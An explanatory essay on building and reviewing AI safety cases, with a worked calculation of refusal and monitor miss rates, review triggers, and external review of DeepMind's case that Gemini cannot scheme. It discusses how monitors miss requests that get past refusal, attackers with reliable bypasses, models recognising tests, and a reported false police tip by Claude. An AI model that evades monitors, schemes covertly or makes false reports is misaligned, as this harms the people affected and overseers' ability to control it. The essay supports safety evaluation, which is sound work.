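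### A worked case for one prohibited completion a year

Suppose a developer claims that its system produces fewer than one prohibited completion a year on average, meaning an answer or action that breaks its policy. Its safety case might contain these claims, with invented numbers:

- Users send 10 prohibited requests a day, or 3,650 a year.
- The model's trained refusal fails on 1% of them.
- A monitor examines all traffic and misses 5% of the prohibited requests that get past refusal.
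- The system in use is the one that the developer tested.

The expected number of prohibited completions is

3,650 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1.8 a year.

The claim therefore fails even if every number is right, and by much more if refusal and the monitor tend to miss the same requests. For example, if the monitor misses half of what gets past refusal, about 18 prohibited completions get through.

To meet the target, the monitor would have to miss fewer than 2.7% of the requests that get past refusal. Any it doesn't examine count as misses, so even a perfect monitor would have to examine more than 97.3% of the requests that get past refusal.

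The developer could also test the target directly. One failure a year is one in 3,650 requests, so by the rule of three the developer needs 3 × 3,650 = 10,950 representative attempts without a failure. Testing the monitor separately takes about as many attempts. Showing a miss rate below 2.7% requires about 110 prohibited requests that got past refusal, and if refusal fails 1% of the time, collecting them takes about 11,000 attempts. Using a version of the model that never refuses would be quicker, but many of the requests would be ones the original model refuses. Requests that get past refusal may be unusually well disguised, which would make them harder for the monitor to catch too.

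Even a system that meets the target on average will produce prohibited completions in some years. If they occur independently at an average of one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%. A hospital that wants a 95% chance of a year with no prohibited completions needs an average of about 0.05 a year, and the direct test then takes about 219,000 attempts.

| Kind of evidence | What it can supply | What remains an assumption |
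| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | The formula and the 10,950 attempts | Attempts are independent and representative |
| Controlled experiments | The 1%, the 5% and the rate of joint misses on known test requests | Real requests resemble the test requests |
| Outside tests | Proof that a bypass exists, and how long it took to find | Attackers do no better than the testers |
| Records from use | Coverage, response times and the number of prohibited requests found | The number nobody found |
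| Attestation | Which version handled a given request | The same version handled requests without a proof |
| Explanation methods | Reasons to doubt a result, such as signs that the model recognised a test | All the rates |

The estimate of 10 prohibited requests a day is the least reliable number in the case, because the developer sees only the ones that a person or system catches. If the true number is 20, the expected number of completions doubles.

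Determined attackers are a bigger problem. Someone who uses a reliable bypass ten times in an afternoon gets ten prohibited completions, several times the expected total for the year. The safety case must therefore either explicitly exclude such attackers or include evidence of how quickly the developer finds and closes bypasses. At ten completions a day, the one-month limit in Clymer and colleagues' case would allow about 300. A month may be short enough if a novice needs many months to prepare the harm, but it is too long if each completion does harm by itself.

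With these numbers, the developer should make a weaker claim. It could defend "under twenty a year from people who do not search for a bypass" if tests of both layers together showed that the monitor misses at most half of what gets past refusal, and if the assumption of 10 requests a day also had some support. A hospital might accept that claim for a chatbot that answers staff questions but not for an agent that can change prescriptions.

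### When to reopen the case

A safety case expires when one of its claims stops being true, and the developer should decide in advance which events will force a review. At a minimum, these should:

- The developer updates the model. The old test results for refusal and the monitor may then no longer apply.
- The system gets a new use. A hospital that gives its chatbot access to patient records changes both the requests it receives and the damage a failure can do.
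- Someone finds a new type of attack. The old test requests are then no longer representative, even if the system still handles them perfectly.
- Coverage falls. In the worked case, a drop from 100% to 90% raises the expected number of prohibited completions from 1.8 to 5.3, assuming the gap affects prohibited and permitted requests equally.

An incident or a sudden rise in flagged requests should also prompt a review, since either may show that an assumption was wrong from the start. Regular reassessment can catch changes that trigger none of these reviews.

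Frontier models change so often that the worked case would probably need reopening several times before its year was over. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, which he considers a long gap now. The report therefore did not cover the false tip that Claude submitted to the Philadelphia police on 18 July.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a plan to pause all affected runs when a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate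 the case. Pausing is a stronger commitment than promising to update the document, because training stops while people check whether the argument still holds.

### Confirmation bias and outside review

People who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. This contributed to a disaster in 2006, when an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that a widespread assumption that the plane was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case.

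A developer can counter this by assigning someone to attack the case. In a process that AISI described in 2025, a red team can reject a case and return it to its writer before any decision-maker sees it. OpenAI's guidelines, according to 卜, require another employee to write a dissenting report that independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the heads of safety and research, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. But these people all work for the company and may share its interest in continuing.

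Outsiders have less reason than its developer to want a system released. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and set out to show that the system was unsafe. DeepMind had argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini did not meet both requirements.

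The reviewers searched each step of the argument for defeaters, which are specific reasons it might fail, and wrote counter-cases against important parts of the argument. They found that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In 2024, for example, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed through ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. They recommend that reviewers assess the risks individually before reading the developer's analysis or discussing it as a group, so that they aren't led by the developer's view or each other's.

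External review can also find flaws in an argument even when its conclusion is correct, which someone who already believed the conclusion might not look for. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small internal survey and counted a missing answer as negative.

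But a review can help only if somebody commissions it or the developer publishes enough for outsiders to do one. thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Reviews are also slow. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months over three months, and a developer may well replace the model in that time. Many of their objections would still apply to the next model's safety case, though, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the system it was arguing was safe included the model's tools and guardrails.
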